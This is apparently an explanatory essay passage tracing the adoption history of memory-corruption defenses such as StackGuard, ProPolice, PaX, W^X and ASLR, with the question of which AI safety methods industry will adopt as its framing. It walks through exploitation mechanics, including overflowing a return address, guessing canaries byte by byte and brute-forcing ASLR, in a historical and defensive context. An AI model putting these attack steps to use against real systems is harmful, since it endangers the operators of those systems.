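# Why some systems security defenses were adopted by industry and others were not, and what this implies for AI safety methods

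## How memory-corruption attacks work and how defenses are judged

Systems security is the study of how to keep attackers from taking over computers through flaws in operating systems, browsers, servers and other basic software. Much of that software is written in C or C++, which give programmers direct control over memory and leave them responsible for using it correctly. A memory-corruption error is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Since the 1970s, researchers have proposed many defenses that find such errors, prevent them, make them harder to exploit or limit the damage afterwards. A few of these now come with almost every computer and phone. Others were adopted only after decades, or in a weaker form, or not at all. Industry's choices depended partly on cost and incentives. Safety methods for AI systems also have costs for developers, so the same question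 of which ones industry will adopt applies to them.

### One overflow, byte by byte

When a program calls a function, the processor writes the return address, which is where the program will resume afterwards, onto the stack. This region of memory also holds the function's local variables, so the return address sits a few bytes away from what may be untrusted text received over the network.

In *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* (1996), the pseudonymous Aleph One worked through the consequences on a 32-bit Intel machine running Linux. The example function copies whatever string its caller supplies into a 16-byte buffer. It uses the C routine strcpy, which copies until it reaches a zero byte and never checks whether the string fits. The next 4 bytes in memory after the buffer hold the saved frame pointer, which the calling function uses to find its own variables again, and the 4 bytes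 after that hold the return address.

If the function receives 255 copies of the letter A plus the closing zero byte, 240 of those 256 bytes land outside the buffer. Bytes 17 to 20 replace the saved frame pointer. Bytes 21 to 24 replace the return address with four As, which the processor reads as the number 0x41414141. When the function finishes, the processor tries to fetch its next instruction from that address, which lies outside the program's memory, so the program crashes.

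An attacker can run their own code instead of just crashing the program. If the buffer holds machine code instead of As, and bytes 21 to 24 hold the buffer's address, the processor runs that code when the function returns, with all the program's permissions. Aleph One's code starts a shell, a command prompt where the attacker can type further commands.

### The Morris worm

The technique had already worked on a large scale eight years earlier. On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, began to spread through the Internet. One of its targets was fingerd, a background program on Unix machines that returned information about their users. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) explains that fingerd read each request with the C routine gets, which does not check whether the input fits in the buffer. The buffer held 512 bytes and the worm sent 536. The extra bytes overwrote a return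 address so that it pointed back into the buffer, where a few instructions for the VAX, a minicomputer of the time, started a shell for the worm.

This worked on only one type of machine. On Sun workstations the same 536 bytes crashed fingerd, though Spafford thought that anyone could have written a Sun version within hours. The worm also spread through a debugging option in the mail program sendmail, guessed passwords, and lists of machines that trusted one another. It infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a review for Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO). Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, put the Internet at about 60,000 machines. That would mean the worm infected up to a tenth of the network, but this counts all its methods, and it is unclear how many of the infections came from the overflow. University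 experts had cleared most sites within two days, and GAO found no permanent damage.

Spafford (1988) complained in *The Internet Worm Program* that experienced C programmers already knew the danger of `gets` and similar routines but kept using them, and that the forthcoming ANSI C standard would make those routines official. He wanted replacements that take the buffer size as an argument, and an audit of every server program for the old calls. Berkeley, whose version of Unix the worm had attacked, had already done such an audit and found `gets` in only two servers. By 1989 Spafford expected the unsafe routines to stay in use and new flaws to appear as people forgot the worm. His forecast was fair, as Aleph One's article opens with a list of newly discovered overflows, including one in sendmail.

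### Where a defense can break the chain

In a footnote, Eichin and Rochlis described another server program at MIT, mostly copied from fingerd, that had the same flaw. The worm's attack would have failed there because the program exits instead of returning, so it never uses the damaged return address. After a memory error occurs, an attack still needs several other things to go right, and a defender can try to prevent any of them.

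Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), a survey of the field, made this into a general model of six steps. Simplified, and applied to the 16-byte buffer, it looks like this:

| Step | In the overflow example | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pointer becomes invalid | The copy runs past byte 16 | Memory safety |
| 2. The program reads or writes through it | Byte 17 and those after it land outside the buffer | Memory safety |
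| 3. Something important changes | The return address changes | Protecting the integrity of data or code pointers |
| 4. The new value has to be the right one | The attacker needs the buffer's address | Randomizing where things lie in memory |
| 5. The program uses the corrupted value | The function returns | Stack canaries, control-flow integrity |
| 6. Code of the attacker's choosing runs | The processor executes the buffer's contents | Non-executable memory |

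A pointer can become invalid by leaving the bounds of its object, as here, or by outliving the object. In the second case, called a use after free, the program frees a piece of memory but keeps the pointer and uses it after something else has been stored there. If the attacker controls the new contents, the program may read the address of its next function from data the attacker wrote, even without an overflow. Memory safety rules out both errors by keeping every access within its object's bounds (spatial safety) and lifetime (temporal safety). The term "mitigation" applies only to defenses that act from step 3 onwards, which leave the error in place but make it harder to exploit.

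The attack on the 16-byte buffer is **code injection**: the attacker places new machine code in memory and makes the program run it. A defender can stop this at step 6 by preventing the processor from executing anything in memory meant for data. People were discussing this idea on Usenet, an online discussion network, within weeks of the worm. Rahul Dhesi doubted that separating code from data would have helped, because the stack would still hold return addresses for an attacker to overwrite. A reply under the heading *Insecure hardware* said that it "would indeed have helped", although a similar attack might remain possible. Both were partly right, since the defense blocks injected code but leaves return addresses exposed.

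A similar attack is **code reuse**, in which the attacker points the return address at code the program already contains rather than injecting new code. The target can be a whole function, such as the C library's routine for running a system command, or a series of "gadgets", which are short sequences of instructions that each end in a return, so that one leads into the next. Chaining gadgets this way is called return-oriented programming. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that no policy can stop code reuse at step 6, because a program has to be able to run its own code, so the defender has to act earlier. Randomizing the memory layout hides the addresses the attacker needs at step 4, and control-flow integrity verifies at step 5 that a jump goes somewhere the source code allows.

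Randomization and stack canaries both depend on a secret. Canaries are random values that a compiler puts in front of return addresses to reveal an overwrite. An **information leak** is an error that discloses memory contents, and Szekeres and colleagues argue in their survey that an attacker can turn any memory-corruption error into one. A common method in browsers was to overwrite the stored length of a JavaScript string and then read far past the string's end, which revealed addresses. The attacker's script could then compute the rest of the attack on the victim's machine. The survey lists six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both non-executable memory and randomization, five of them with the help of scripting. All six came from one firm, VUPEN, so the list shows that such attacks were possible but is little evidence of how common they were. In the survey's model of attacks, the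 only defense besides memory safety that might stop a leak is encrypting all of a program's data in memory.

A **data-only attack** changes a program's data without diverting its execution. Suppose a server keeps a variable called isAdmin, normally false, and an overflow sets it to true. The program then grants administrator rights by following its own code, so every check on jumps and returns passes. A defense can intervene at step 3, by guarding all data and not just addresses, or at step 5, by checking before each read that the right instruction wrote the value last. A prototype of the step 5 check had an average slowdown of 104%, according to the survey.

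Two kinds of defense fall outside the six steps. Developers use testing and code analysis to look for the error before anyone can attack it. Sandboxes limit what the hijacked program can reach if step 6 happens. Szekeres and colleagues deliberately left out sandboxes because they were studying how to prevent the compromise.

### What people compare

The survey also set out the properties on which defenses differ. One is protection, meaning which of the attacks above a defense stops and how reliably. A defense built on randomness always leaves the attacker some chance of guessing correctly. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) pointed out in a shorter version of the survey that even a defense that detects an attack terminates the program, whereas a programmer who repairs the bug can let the program recover and keep running.

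Overhead is the extra running time or memory a defense adds, as a percentage of what the unprotected program uses. Some defenses double a program's memory use, but for most applications running time matters more to adoption. The survey judges that a running-time overhead of roughly 10% is already too much for most production software. Extra checks add little to the running time of a program that mostly waits for a disk or a network, so a defense shows lower overhead on a server benchmark than on one that keeps the processor busy. Most of the survey's figures come from the inventors of each defense, who used different machines and test programs, and the survey describes them as rough estimates.

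A false positive is an alarm, refusal or crash when nothing was wrong. Vendors tolerate almost none in production, because a crash brings customer complaints, while an attack is only a possibility.

The other three properties concern existing code. A defense is source compatible if it protects a program without changes to its source code. According to Szekeres and colleagues, most industry experts regard a defense that needs annotations or porting as impractical. A defense is binary compatible if protected code still works with compiled libraries that haven't been rebuilt. Defenses that lack binary compatibility often produce false positives as well. For example, if a checker keeps a record of every object in memory and an old library creates an object without registering it, a legal access to that object can stop the program.

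Some otherwise good designs have failed because they could not support separately compiled modules. Several defenses must determine in advance which objects or functions each pointer may legitimately reach, and the answer depends on the whole program. Many programs use the same shared library, so each would in principle need its own copy of the library. Designers can avoid this by putting all permitted targets into one group that works for every program, but the check then misses much of what it should catch. A defense made compatible in this way may be much weaker than the one in the original paper.

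### What counts as adopted

"Adopted" can describe different situations. A defense may exist only as a published prototype, with measurements in a paper and perhaps no code that others can obtain. It may be an option in a compiler or operating system that someone has to know about and turn on, or it may be on by default. Field measurements of how many running systems have the defense are the strongest evidence of adoption, but also the hardest to get.

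An operating system can offer a defense that most of its programs don't fully use. In 2013, most Linux distributions randomized the addresses of libraries by default but left the main program at a fixed address, where an attacker could still find code to reuse. Randomizing the main program as well required compiling it in a relocatable form. Most programs were not compiled this way, because it slowed them by 10% on average on 32-bit machines.

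The worm had shown that insecure defaults can also persist. Several people told Berkeley, at the time of an earlier release, that sendmail shipped with its debugging option on, but the next release kept it on, and so did Sun's. Eichin and Rochlis noted that some sites, including MIT's Project Athena, disabled it themselves; most sites without the source code probably could not. After the attack, Berkeley shipped sendmail with the option off, but Spafford remarked in 1988 that some vendors had yet to issue fixes and users had yet to install them.

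### The puzzle

In 1997 Richard Jones and Paul Kelly published a modified C compiler that checks whether pointers stay inside their objects, to catch the error itself at step 1. StackGuard, the first stack canary, followed in 1998. It checks only for contiguous overwrites that reach a function's return address, just before the function returns. By 2013 canaries were in wide use and no bounds checker protected production software, even though Szekeres and colleagues classed canaries among the techniques that give "the weakest protection".

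Performance overhead explains much, but not all, of which defenses were adopted. Programs compiled with Jones and Kelly's compiler ran 11 to 12 times slower, while canaries slow programs by less than 1%. But the same survey lists an average overhead of 10% for write integrity testing and 16% for the original form of control-flow integrity, and both stop attacks that canaries miss. Neither was in practical use in 2013. The survey considered these overheads low and attributed the lack of adoption to problems with existing libraries and separately compiled modules.

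## Stack canaries, 1998–2014

Crispin Cowan's team at the Oregon Graduate Institute developed StackGuard. Cowan (1997) announced it on 18 December 1997 on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, and the team presented it at the USENIX Security conference the next month. StackGuard was a patch of under 100 lines for GCC, the free C compiler that Linux distributions use. GCC did not include its own canary until 2006, and that canary was neither StackGuard nor IBM's rival patch.

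### How a canary works

*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) added a few instructions to the start and end of every function. On entry, the function pushes the canary onto the stack next to the return address. In the earlier 16-byte buffer example, bytes 17 to 20 would still overwrite the saved frame pointer, but bytes 21 to 24 would now overwrite the canary, and the return address would move to bytes 25 to 28. Just before returning, the function compares the canary on the stack with the original. If they differ, the program reports an attack and exits, because the overflow may also have damaged other data.

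A stack canary works because a copy that overruns its buffer writes bytes in order, so it must overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address. The patch was source and binary compatible.

The team tested StackGuard on eight programs for which they could find working exploits. All eight exploits gave the attacker a shell on the unprotected program and failed on the protected one, including two for overflows that became public only after the team had built StackGuard. But the exploits for Perl and for a display utility called SuperProbe overwrote data other than the return address. They failed only because the canaries had changed the memory layout, and adjusted versions of both succeeded.

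Cowan and colleagues also built a stronger version, MemGuard, which made the return address read-only while its function was running. It stopped the SuperProbe attack as well, but even its faster form made function calls take 5,400% to 8,800% longer, compared with 69% to 125% longer for canaries.

Whole programs slowed down less, because they do other work between calls. With canaries, a tool that indexes source code took 80% longer on a small input and 42% longer on a large one, while a protected copy of GCC took 7% longer to compile a program. Both indexing figures are far above the roughly 10% that Szekeres and colleagues later gave as the limit for production software. Cowan's team argued that only programs with administrator rights needed the protection, and that those programs use little processor time. Wagle and Cowan (2003) reported in another paper called *StackGuard* that the overhead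 on the Apache web server and OpenSSH was too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

### Terminator, random and XOR canaries

If an attacker knows the canary, they can include it at the right place in the overflow and the check will pass. Wagle and Cowan compared three ways to prevent this.

A **terminator canary** is a known value made of characters that end a string: a zero byte, a line feed, a carriage return and the byte 0xFF. An attacker who overflows a buffer through strcpy would have to send the zero byte to reproduce the canary, but strcpy stops copying there. The protection fails if the program copies memory by length rather than up to the end of a string. It can also fail if the attacker can overflow the buffer more than once, because a later write can restore the canary.

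A **random canary** is a secret value that the program chooses each time it starts. It works against any kind of sequential copy, as long as the attacker can't read or guess it.

A **random XOR canary** also detects some attacks that overwrite the return address without changing the canary. Suppose R is the random secret and A is the return address. The function stores C = R ⊕ A, where ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Before returning, the function computes the exclusive or of C and the current return address, and checks that the result is R. If an attacker has changed the return address but not C, the check fails. An attacker who learns R can still compute the right C for any address they choose.

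StackGuard used the XOR form only in mid-1999. For its 2003 version the authors chose terminator canaries, because nearly all stack overflows they knew of came from string operations. Linux now combines two of the ideas. On 64-bit Intel and AMD machines its standard C library uses a random 64-bit canary with a zeroed end, as Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?*

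### Two patches that GCC turned away

The first objection came within a day of the announcement. Newsham (1997) pointed out on Bugtraq that StackGuard protected only the return address, so an attacker could still overwrite other variables. Cowan agreed the same day, but said StackGuard stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain.

In July 1998 someone asked whether egcs, a faster-moving offshoot of GCC that later replaced it, could include StackGuard. A developer replied on GCC's mailing list (1998) that it could, if someone contributed it officially with the legal papers. The developer also thought the approach was limited and complained that its designers had not considered how attackers would adapt. That was a little unfair, since the StackGuard conference paper discusses attacks meant to defeat it and proposes extending the protection to function pointers.

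Meanwhile, the team used its compiler to rebuild whole releases of Red Hat Linux, starting with version 5.1, and distributed them as Immunix. Immunix remained a niche distribution, according to *The story of Propolice*, a history by OpenBSD developer Miod Vallat.

Hiroaki Etoh at IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo wrote the second patch, ProPolice. Besides adding a canary, ProPolice reorders each function's variables so that character arrays sit next to the canary and everything else sits below them. An overflow runs upwards in memory, so it hits the canary and misses the other variables. Etoh (2000), in *gcc stack-smashing protector (for gcc-ss-20001101)*, gave the SuperProbe exploit as his reason. He expected attackers to turn to function pointers once return addresses were protected.

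Etoh sent the patch to GCC in the autumn of 2000. Geoff Keating, a GCC developer, answered that it was large and complex for something of "limited usefulness", and that GCC already had a more general solution in full bounds checking. Full bounds checking was a complete defense but too slow for almost anyone to use, while Etoh's patch was a partial defense with little overhead. Ichikawa (2000) pointed out on the same list that Jones and Kelly's bounds checker could be awfully slow, and that nobody would care about StackGuard if the bounds checker had already solved the problem. By May 2001 Etoh had compiled all of FreeBSD 4.2, including the kernel, with ProPolice and had made a protected version of Red Hat 6.2. Etoh (2001) reported that people were using both without trouble.

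The GCC developers' other complaints were about procedure. In January 2003 Joseph Myers (2003) told Etoh that nobody could review the patch properly until it had documentation, test cases and correct comments. It also had to apply to GCC's current development code, but Etoh kept basing it on finished releases. Myers suggested starting with a patch for the basic canary alone. When Etoh tried again in September 2004, the patch was still for a release, GCC 3.4, and Jaeger (2004) asked for one against the current code.

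### OpenBSD and Microsoft

OpenBSD keeps its own modified copy of GCC with the rest of its source code, so it did not have to wait. In June 2002 the project had to publish several security fixes, and Vallat recalls that its developers then began trying to make errors harder to exploit as well as removing them. One developer remembered StackGuard and found ProPolice.

Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, insisted that ProPolice work on all seven processor families OpenBSD supported before it was added. Some were old and unusual. On a Motorola 68040 workstation, the protected compiler crashed while recompiling itself. Vallat gave Etoh remote access to machines in his own lab, and Etoh fixed the patch for one processor after another. He did not finish in time for the 3.2 release. On 2 December 2002 the patch went into OpenBSD's source code, on by default, and the next day Vallat reported that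 it broke a calculator program on Alpha machines. OpenBSD 3.3 shipped in 2003 with its programs and third-party packages protected, but not its kernel. The new port to HP's PA-RISC processor was also left unprotected, because the stack grows in the opposite direction there and a canary in the usual place would miss some overflows.

Two security-minded Linux distributions, Adamantix and Gentoo Hardened, were also shipping the modified compiler by August 2003, according to Busser (2003).

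Microsoft had its own version, the /GS option in Visual C++ .NET, by February 2002. The compiler's source code is closed, so Wagle and Cowan examined the machine code it produced. In early 2003 they found the same XOR calculation that StackGuard used in 1999, with the canary moved to protect the saved frame pointer too. They noted that Microsoft made canaries a standard feature before GCC did, although the idea started in GCC. Like OpenBSD, Microsoft controlled its own compiler and needed nobody else's approval.

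### What GCC merged

Wagle and Cowan proposed in May 2003 that GCC adopt StackGuard, which they had by then written three times. The first version hooked into the part of GCC 2.7.2 that generates the opening and closing instructions of each function. Those parts of the compiler changed so much that they had to rewrite StackGuard completely for GCC 2.92, and again for GCC 2.95 and its successors. Anyone who maintains a patch separately from the compiler has to keep up with every such change.

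The third version protected the saved frame pointer, which attackers had exploited in earlier versions, and no longer interfered with debuggers and other programs that read the stack. But it was unfinished. One C library function compiled incorrectly when its developers rebuilt Red Hat 8. They had yet to complete their benchmarks and were still transferring the copyright to the Free Software Foundation, which owns GCC. In August, Cowan (2003) wrote that his company was still trying to meet GCC's criteria.

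In May 2005, Richard Henderson, a compiler developer at Red Hat, posted a new implementation to GCC's patch list (2005). Henderson (2005) said it was "logically" based on ProPolice but was "a complete rewrite." It did what ProPolice did with 757 added lines, compared with 3,197 in IBM's patch. Etoh had needed special handling throughout the compiler to track where each variable would go. New internals in GCC 4 let Henderson decide the position of all variables at the start, which made most of that code unnecessary, but his version at first worked only on 32-bit and 64-bit x86 processors.

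So the final version was easy to write because of the same changes inside GCC that had made StackGuard hard to maintain. Judging by the e-mails, maintenance was probably only part of the reason for the delay. GCC's developers also doubted that a partial defense was worth having, and the outsiders who wrote the patches struggled with the project's rules, while Henderson already knew both the rules and the compiler.

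GCC 4.1, the first release with the stack protector, came out in February 2006. In September 2005, van de Ven (2005) said in *Pro Police stack detector and GCC 4.1* that Red Hat had already copied the protector into its GCC 4.0 and had been building the development version of Fedora with it for some time. Ubuntu's developers first tested the protector on major packages such as Firefox, Apache and Python. According to their plan on the Ubuntu Wiki, they decided against rebuilding everything at once so that they could easily switch the protector off if it broke things. A changelog on Launchpad, Ubuntu's development site, shows that the protector was on by default in Ubuntu's compiler by 2007.

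### The "strong" variant

GCC's `-fstack-protector` option adds canaries only to functions with character arrays of at least 8 bytes. Wagle and Cowan had criticized ProPolice for the same choice, because an overflow can start in other kinds of data. GCC also had a slower option that protects every function. Google used it for Chrome OS, its laptop operating system, and found the performance penalty too high.

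Han Shen (2012) of Google therefore proposed a third option in June 2012, `-fstack-protector-strong`, which Google had already used for half a year to build Chromium OS, the open-source version of Chrome OS. It protects a function if it contains an array of any type or size, passes on the address of a local variable, or uses a variable that the programmer has assigned to a processor register. Three months later, in *status of -fstack-protector-strong?*, Cook (2012) asked what still had to be done before GCC's maintainers could accept the patch. They accepted a basic version in 2013 and released it in GCC 4.9 in 2014.

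Cook (2014) measured the difference on the Linux kernel in January 2014. The ordinary option protected 1,015 of 36,110 functions (2.8%) and made the kernel's code 0.33% larger. The strong option protected 7,401 (20.5%) and made it 2.24% larger. Linux 3.14 offered both. In a message archived by LWN, Ingo Molnar, who sent the change to Linus Torvalds, wrote that he kept the weaker settings because the strong one had "non-trivial costs". Cook (2013) had found no measurable change in speed.

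Later measurements agree with Cook. Depuydt and colleagues compiled a standard set of processor-heavy benchmarks with the strong option and found an average slowdown of 0.09% in one half of the set and 0.42% in the other. With canaries in every function, the slowdowns were 2.18% and 3.21%. Most of the improvement since 1998 may therefore come from leaving canaries out where an overflow is unlikely, although processors and compilers have changed too.

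Chrome OS already used the strong option by default. Cook expected Ubuntu's compiler to do the same, and Arch Linux (2014) planned to adopt the option when GCC 4.9 arrived. A draft page by Klondike on Gentoo's wiki described the same plan, and the hardened edition would put canaries in every function. Depuydt and colleagues cite a survey that found canaries in 85% of desktop binaries.

### What canaries miss

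An attacker who can choose where to write can change the return address without altering the canary, though an XOR canary detects this change. Overflows on the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs, do not reach a canary. On the stack, an overflow from one array can overwrite another before reaching the canary. According to Red Hat, some systems store the reference copy of the canary a few kilobytes past the end of a thread's stack, so a long enough overflow can set both copies to the same value.

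Leaks are a more general problem because a program typically uses the same canary in all its functions. An attacker who reads it once, for example from stack memory left over from an earlier call, can use it to pass the check in any of them.

On some servers, an attacker can work out the canary without a leak. Many Unix servers create a copy of themselves, a child process, for each connection, and every child inherits the parent's canary. If the attacker's overflow crashes a child, the parent creates another with the same canary. An attacker who controls the exact length of the overflow can therefore guess the canary one byte at a time. A wrong guess crashes the child, so the attacker tries values for the first byte until a child keeps running, then moves to the second. Each byte has 256 possible values, so all eight take at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts, and about half that on average. Guessing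 the whole 64-bit canary at once could take up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, or about 18 billion billion. Both maximums are lower on Linux because the end of its canary is zeroed.

Giving each child process a new canary would prevent this, because the attacker would lose all progress after each crash. In 1998, Cowan and colleagues foresaw that attackers might guess the canary and suggested restarting an attacked program under MemGuard, but Wagle and Cowan's history of StackGuard's three releases mentions only canaries.

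### Do shadow stacks make canaries redundant?

Newer processors can keep a second, protected copy of every return address, called a shadow stack, and stop the program if the two differ. In December 2024, Depuydt and colleagues tested whether programs with this protection still need canaries. They compiled small test programs with deliberate errors, taken from a public collection, using GCC and Clang, the other major open-source C compiler. About 6,000 of these programs had an overflow that at least one of the two defenses could detect.

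Shadow stacks caught more overflows than canaries in optimized code, which is what most vendors release, but fewer than the best canary options in unoptimized code. Across all settings, shadow stacks detected 1,217 cases that canaries missed, and canaries detected 163 that shadow stacks missed.

The position of the variables explained much of the difference. The canary options also move arrays to the top of the function's variables, as ProPolice did. Without this reordering, an overflow may end in another variable before it reaches the return address, and a shadow stack won't detect it. Depuydt and colleagues modified Clang to reorder the variables without adding canaries. With shadow stacks on, this version caught substantially more overflows than canaries did, and it slowed the two halves of the benchmark set by 0.80% and 0.25%.

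So on processors with shadow stacks, Etoh's reordering may be more useful than the canary. However, the test programs contain ordinary programming mistakes, and the tests did not include an attacker who adapts. An attacker who can guess the original return address can write it back and continue the overflow into data further up the stack. Depuydt and colleagues warn that return addresses are easier to guess than random canaries.

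## Non-executable memory and address randomization, 2000–2017

Canaries don't stop the processor from running code in a buffer or the attacker from knowing the buffer's address, and the 16-byte overflow relied on both. PaX, a patch for the Linux kernel, prevented both. The PaX Team (2000) announced it on the Bugtraq mailing list on 28 October 2000, in *announcing PaX*. The first version kept the processor from executing data. In July 2001 the team added address space layout randomization (ASLR), which puts the parts of a program at different addresses each time it starts. Every major desktop and phone operating system now has both defenses, but several shipped weaker versions first, and many Linux programs stayed at fixed addresses for another fifteen years.

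### A spare-time project

The PaX Team was mostly one programmer from Hungary who goes by the name pipacs. In *Phrack Prophile on The PaX Team* (TCLH, 2009), he told the editors of the hacker magazine Phrack that he started during a summer between two jobs, after working for a startup that wanted to build intrusion prevention for Windows. Some friends joined him to write a Windows version but dropped out. One weekend in October he tried Linux instead, and it worked almost at once. He considered a patent but decided to give the code away, which some people thought was crazy.

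University researchers had already proposed the general idea. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) compared computers to a species with too little genetic variety. Because every copy of a program is identical, an attack that works on one machine works on all of them. They wanted compilers and operating systems to randomize everything a programming language leaves unspecified, including memory layout.

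As a demonstration, Forrest and colleagues changed GCC to add between 8 and 64 random bytes to every stack allocation larger than 16 bytes, so that an attacker no longer knew how far the return address was from the buffer. The change stopped a published attack on lpr, the Linux printing program, and made a negligible difference to processor time in the two programs they measured. They knew of no security system that had adopted the principle. They also noted that an attacker could get around their prototype by jumping to a second copy of the attacker's input, which Linux kept at a predictable address.

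Researchers expected randomization to take less work the later it happened, because a program randomized as it loads doesn't need a separate compiled copy for each machine. In PaX, the kernel picked new addresses whenever a program started, and it could randomize the stack and shared libraries without recompilation.

### Non-executable pages without a hardware bit

A processor divides memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and a page table records what a program may do with each one. On the 32-bit Intel processors of 2000, a page-table entry could block writes to a page or reserve it for the kernel, but it could not block execution while still allowing reads.

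PaX built the missing permission out of a cache. Consulting the page table for every access would be slow, so the processor keeps recently used entries in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Intel's processors had two of these from the Pentium onwards, one for instructions and one for data. PaX's first method, PAGEEXEC, marks each data page as reserved for the kernel. PaX's developers describe what happens when a program touches such a page:

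1. The processor finds no entry in the TLB, reads the page table, sees that the program has no access and hands control to the kernel.
2. The kernel compares the address the program wanted with the address of its current instruction. If they are the same, the program was trying to execute the page, and the kernel terminates it.
3. If they differ, the program only wanted data. The kernel opens the page for a moment, reads from it so that the processor stores the permissive entry in the data TLB, and closes the page again.

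The program can now use the page as data, but an attempt to execute it goes through the instruction TLB and fails.

This method requires an extra trip to the kernel whenever a data page's entry is no longer in the TLB, which was very slow on the Pentium 4. A post in the *PaX* thread on the mailing list of grsecurity, a larger set of Linux security patches that includes PaX, put the slowdown at perhaps a hundredfold but acknowledged that probably nobody had measured it. In 2002 PaX added a second method, SEGMEXEC, which used an older feature of Intel processors called segmentation. It was much faster but halved the address space available to each program.

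Neither method helps if the attacker can get the page's permissions changed. PaX therefore also blocked programs from making writable memory executable. PaX's developers acknowledged that this broke programs that generate code while they run, and they let users relax the rule for individual programs. The exemptions required no changes to source code, but someone had to know which programs needed them.

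People already knew how to get around non-executable memory. Sun's Solaris had an optional non-executable stack in January 1997, and a programmer known as Solar Designer released one for Linux that April. Four months later he described how to bypass it by returning into the C library, according to *W^X* on isopenbsdsecu.re, a site that examines OpenBSD's security claims. Critics often cited this kind of code reuse as a reason to dismiss non-executable stacks.

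PaX's developers thought this was bad reasoning. If one defense stops only injected code and another stops only code reuse, an attacker can evade either one alone by switching to the other kind of attack. A critic who judges the defenses separately will therefore call both useless, although together they block both kinds of attack. GCC's developers had judged canaries in much the same way. In 2001 PaX had no complete defense against code reuse, so the team used ASLR, which it had meant as "a stopgap measure" (PaX Team, 2012, *20 Years of PaX*).

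### How much randomness fits into 32 bits

ASLR moves whole regions of memory, and everything inside a region keeps its relative position. On 32-bit Intel machines, PaX randomized 16 bits each of the addresses of the main program and the region containing the shared libraries, and 24 bits of the stack's address.

Libraries have to start at the beginning of a hardware page, so the lowest 12 bits of their 32-bit addresses can't vary. PaX also left the top 4 bits alone, because changing them would break up the space that programs need for large blocks of memory. That leaves 32 − 12 − 4 = 16 bits to randomize, or 65,536 possible positions. The stack gets 8 more bits because it can move in steps of 16 bytes instead of whole pages.

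Let N be the number of random bits the attacker has to guess and x the number of attempts. PaX's developers distinguished two cases. If the layout changes after every failed attempt, the attacker's chance of having succeeded is

P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ˣ.

If the layout stays the same, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess, and the chance is

P = x / 2ᴺ.

With N = 16 and 65,536 attempts, the first formula gives about 63% and the second 100%. If an attack needs a stack address and a library address at the same time, the attacker must guess 24 + 16 = 40 bits, or about a trillion combinations.

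In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) found an attack that required guessing only the 16 random bits. They tested it against the Apache web server on a Linux machine with PaX's non-executable memory and ASLR switched on. Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modelled on a real error in an Oracle add-on.

Each attempt overwrote a return address with a guess at the location of usleep, a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the child process and closed the connection immediately, and Apache's parent process then created another child with the same memory layout. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Since the library moves as one block, the attackers could then work out the address of every other function in it, including system, which runs a shell command. The second step also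 required the address of their command, which they did not have to guess because a pointer to it was already on the stack.

The attack needed at most 65,536 attempts and about 32,768 on average. In ten trials it took an average of 216 seconds, with a minimum of 29 and a maximum of 810. Each attempt sent 200 bytes, so an attack sent about 6.4 megabytes on average.

Giving each child process a new layout would have only doubled the expected number of attempts, from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶. Fresh values help much more with canaries, where they defeat an attacker who guesses one byte at a time. Shacham's team guessed all 16 bits at once, so a new layout would have erased no partial progress.

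PaX's developers had foreseen brute force against servers like Apache. They recommended combining ASLR with a program that notices repeated crashes and reacts, although PaX did not include one. Shacham and colleagues doubted that any reaction would be sensible. An administrator can't diagnose an attack in 216 seconds, and if the program shuts the server down automatically, anyone who can crash the server can take it offline. Shacham and colleagues cited reports that an outage cost Amazon about $180,000 an hour.

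They concluded that on 32-bit machines PaX's ASLR did little more than slow worms slightly. That was too harsh a verdict on the defense as a whole. Their attack depended on a server that keeps replacing crashed processes, and a desktop program opened once doesn't give an attacker thousands of tries. They also said that defenses against the overflow, such as canaries, could have stopped the attack. The PaX Team, writing as pageexec (2004) in *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, replied that the paper had "some glaring mistakes" but gave a good overview.

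The most useful recommendation in "On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" was to move to 64-bit processors, which would have at least 40 bits to randomize. At the speed of the Apache attack, about 150 attempts a second, guessing 40 bits would take more than a century on average. Information leaks remained a problem because extra address bits do not prevent them.

### OpenBSD and Red Hat

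OpenBSD adopted non-executable memory soon after it found ProPolice. Version 3.2, in November 2002, made the stack and heap non-executable on several processors. Version 3.3 introduced W^X ("write xor execute"), a rule that no page may be writable and executable at the same time. At first the rule covered only processors whose hardware made it easy to enforce. Version 3.4 extended it to ordinary PCs in November 2003. De Raadt (2003) expected that W^X, ProPolice and two further defenses would together be "a royal pain in the ass" for attackers. PaX's developers had made the same argument for combining partial defenses.

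The PaX and OpenBSD projects did not get on. *PaX: The Guaranteed End of Arbitrary Code Execution*, a talk by grsecurity's developer Brad Spengler, compares PaX with its competitors. Its comparison with OpenBSD includes a section on what each system guarantees when a program asks to change its memory permissions. The website isopenbsdsecu.re sides with PaX on this point because OpenBSD forbade memory that was writable and executable at once, but still let a program write a page first and make it executable afterwards. De Raadt claimed as late as 2023 that OpenBSD was the first system to use such protection on every possible platform, but according to the site, PaX had it in October 2000.

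OpenBSD was also slow to enforce its own rule on every program. It did not refuse violations by default in the base system until version 6.0, released in 2016, as OSnews reported. Third-party programs that need an exception must be specially marked and stored on a disk partition where the administrator allows exceptions.

Red Hat chose an approximation with minimal overhead. In May 2003 its kernel developer Ingo Molnar published Exec Shield, which tracks the highest address at which a program has executable memory and forbids execution above it. Anything below that address remains executable, so in practice usually only the stack was protected, according to a comparison on the Ubuntu Wiki, which also rates Exec Shield's address randomization below PaX's. But Red Hat could ship it to customers without the Pentium 4 problem or the halved address space. Red Hat added Exec Shield to its enterprise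 version in September 2004.

### Windows after the worms

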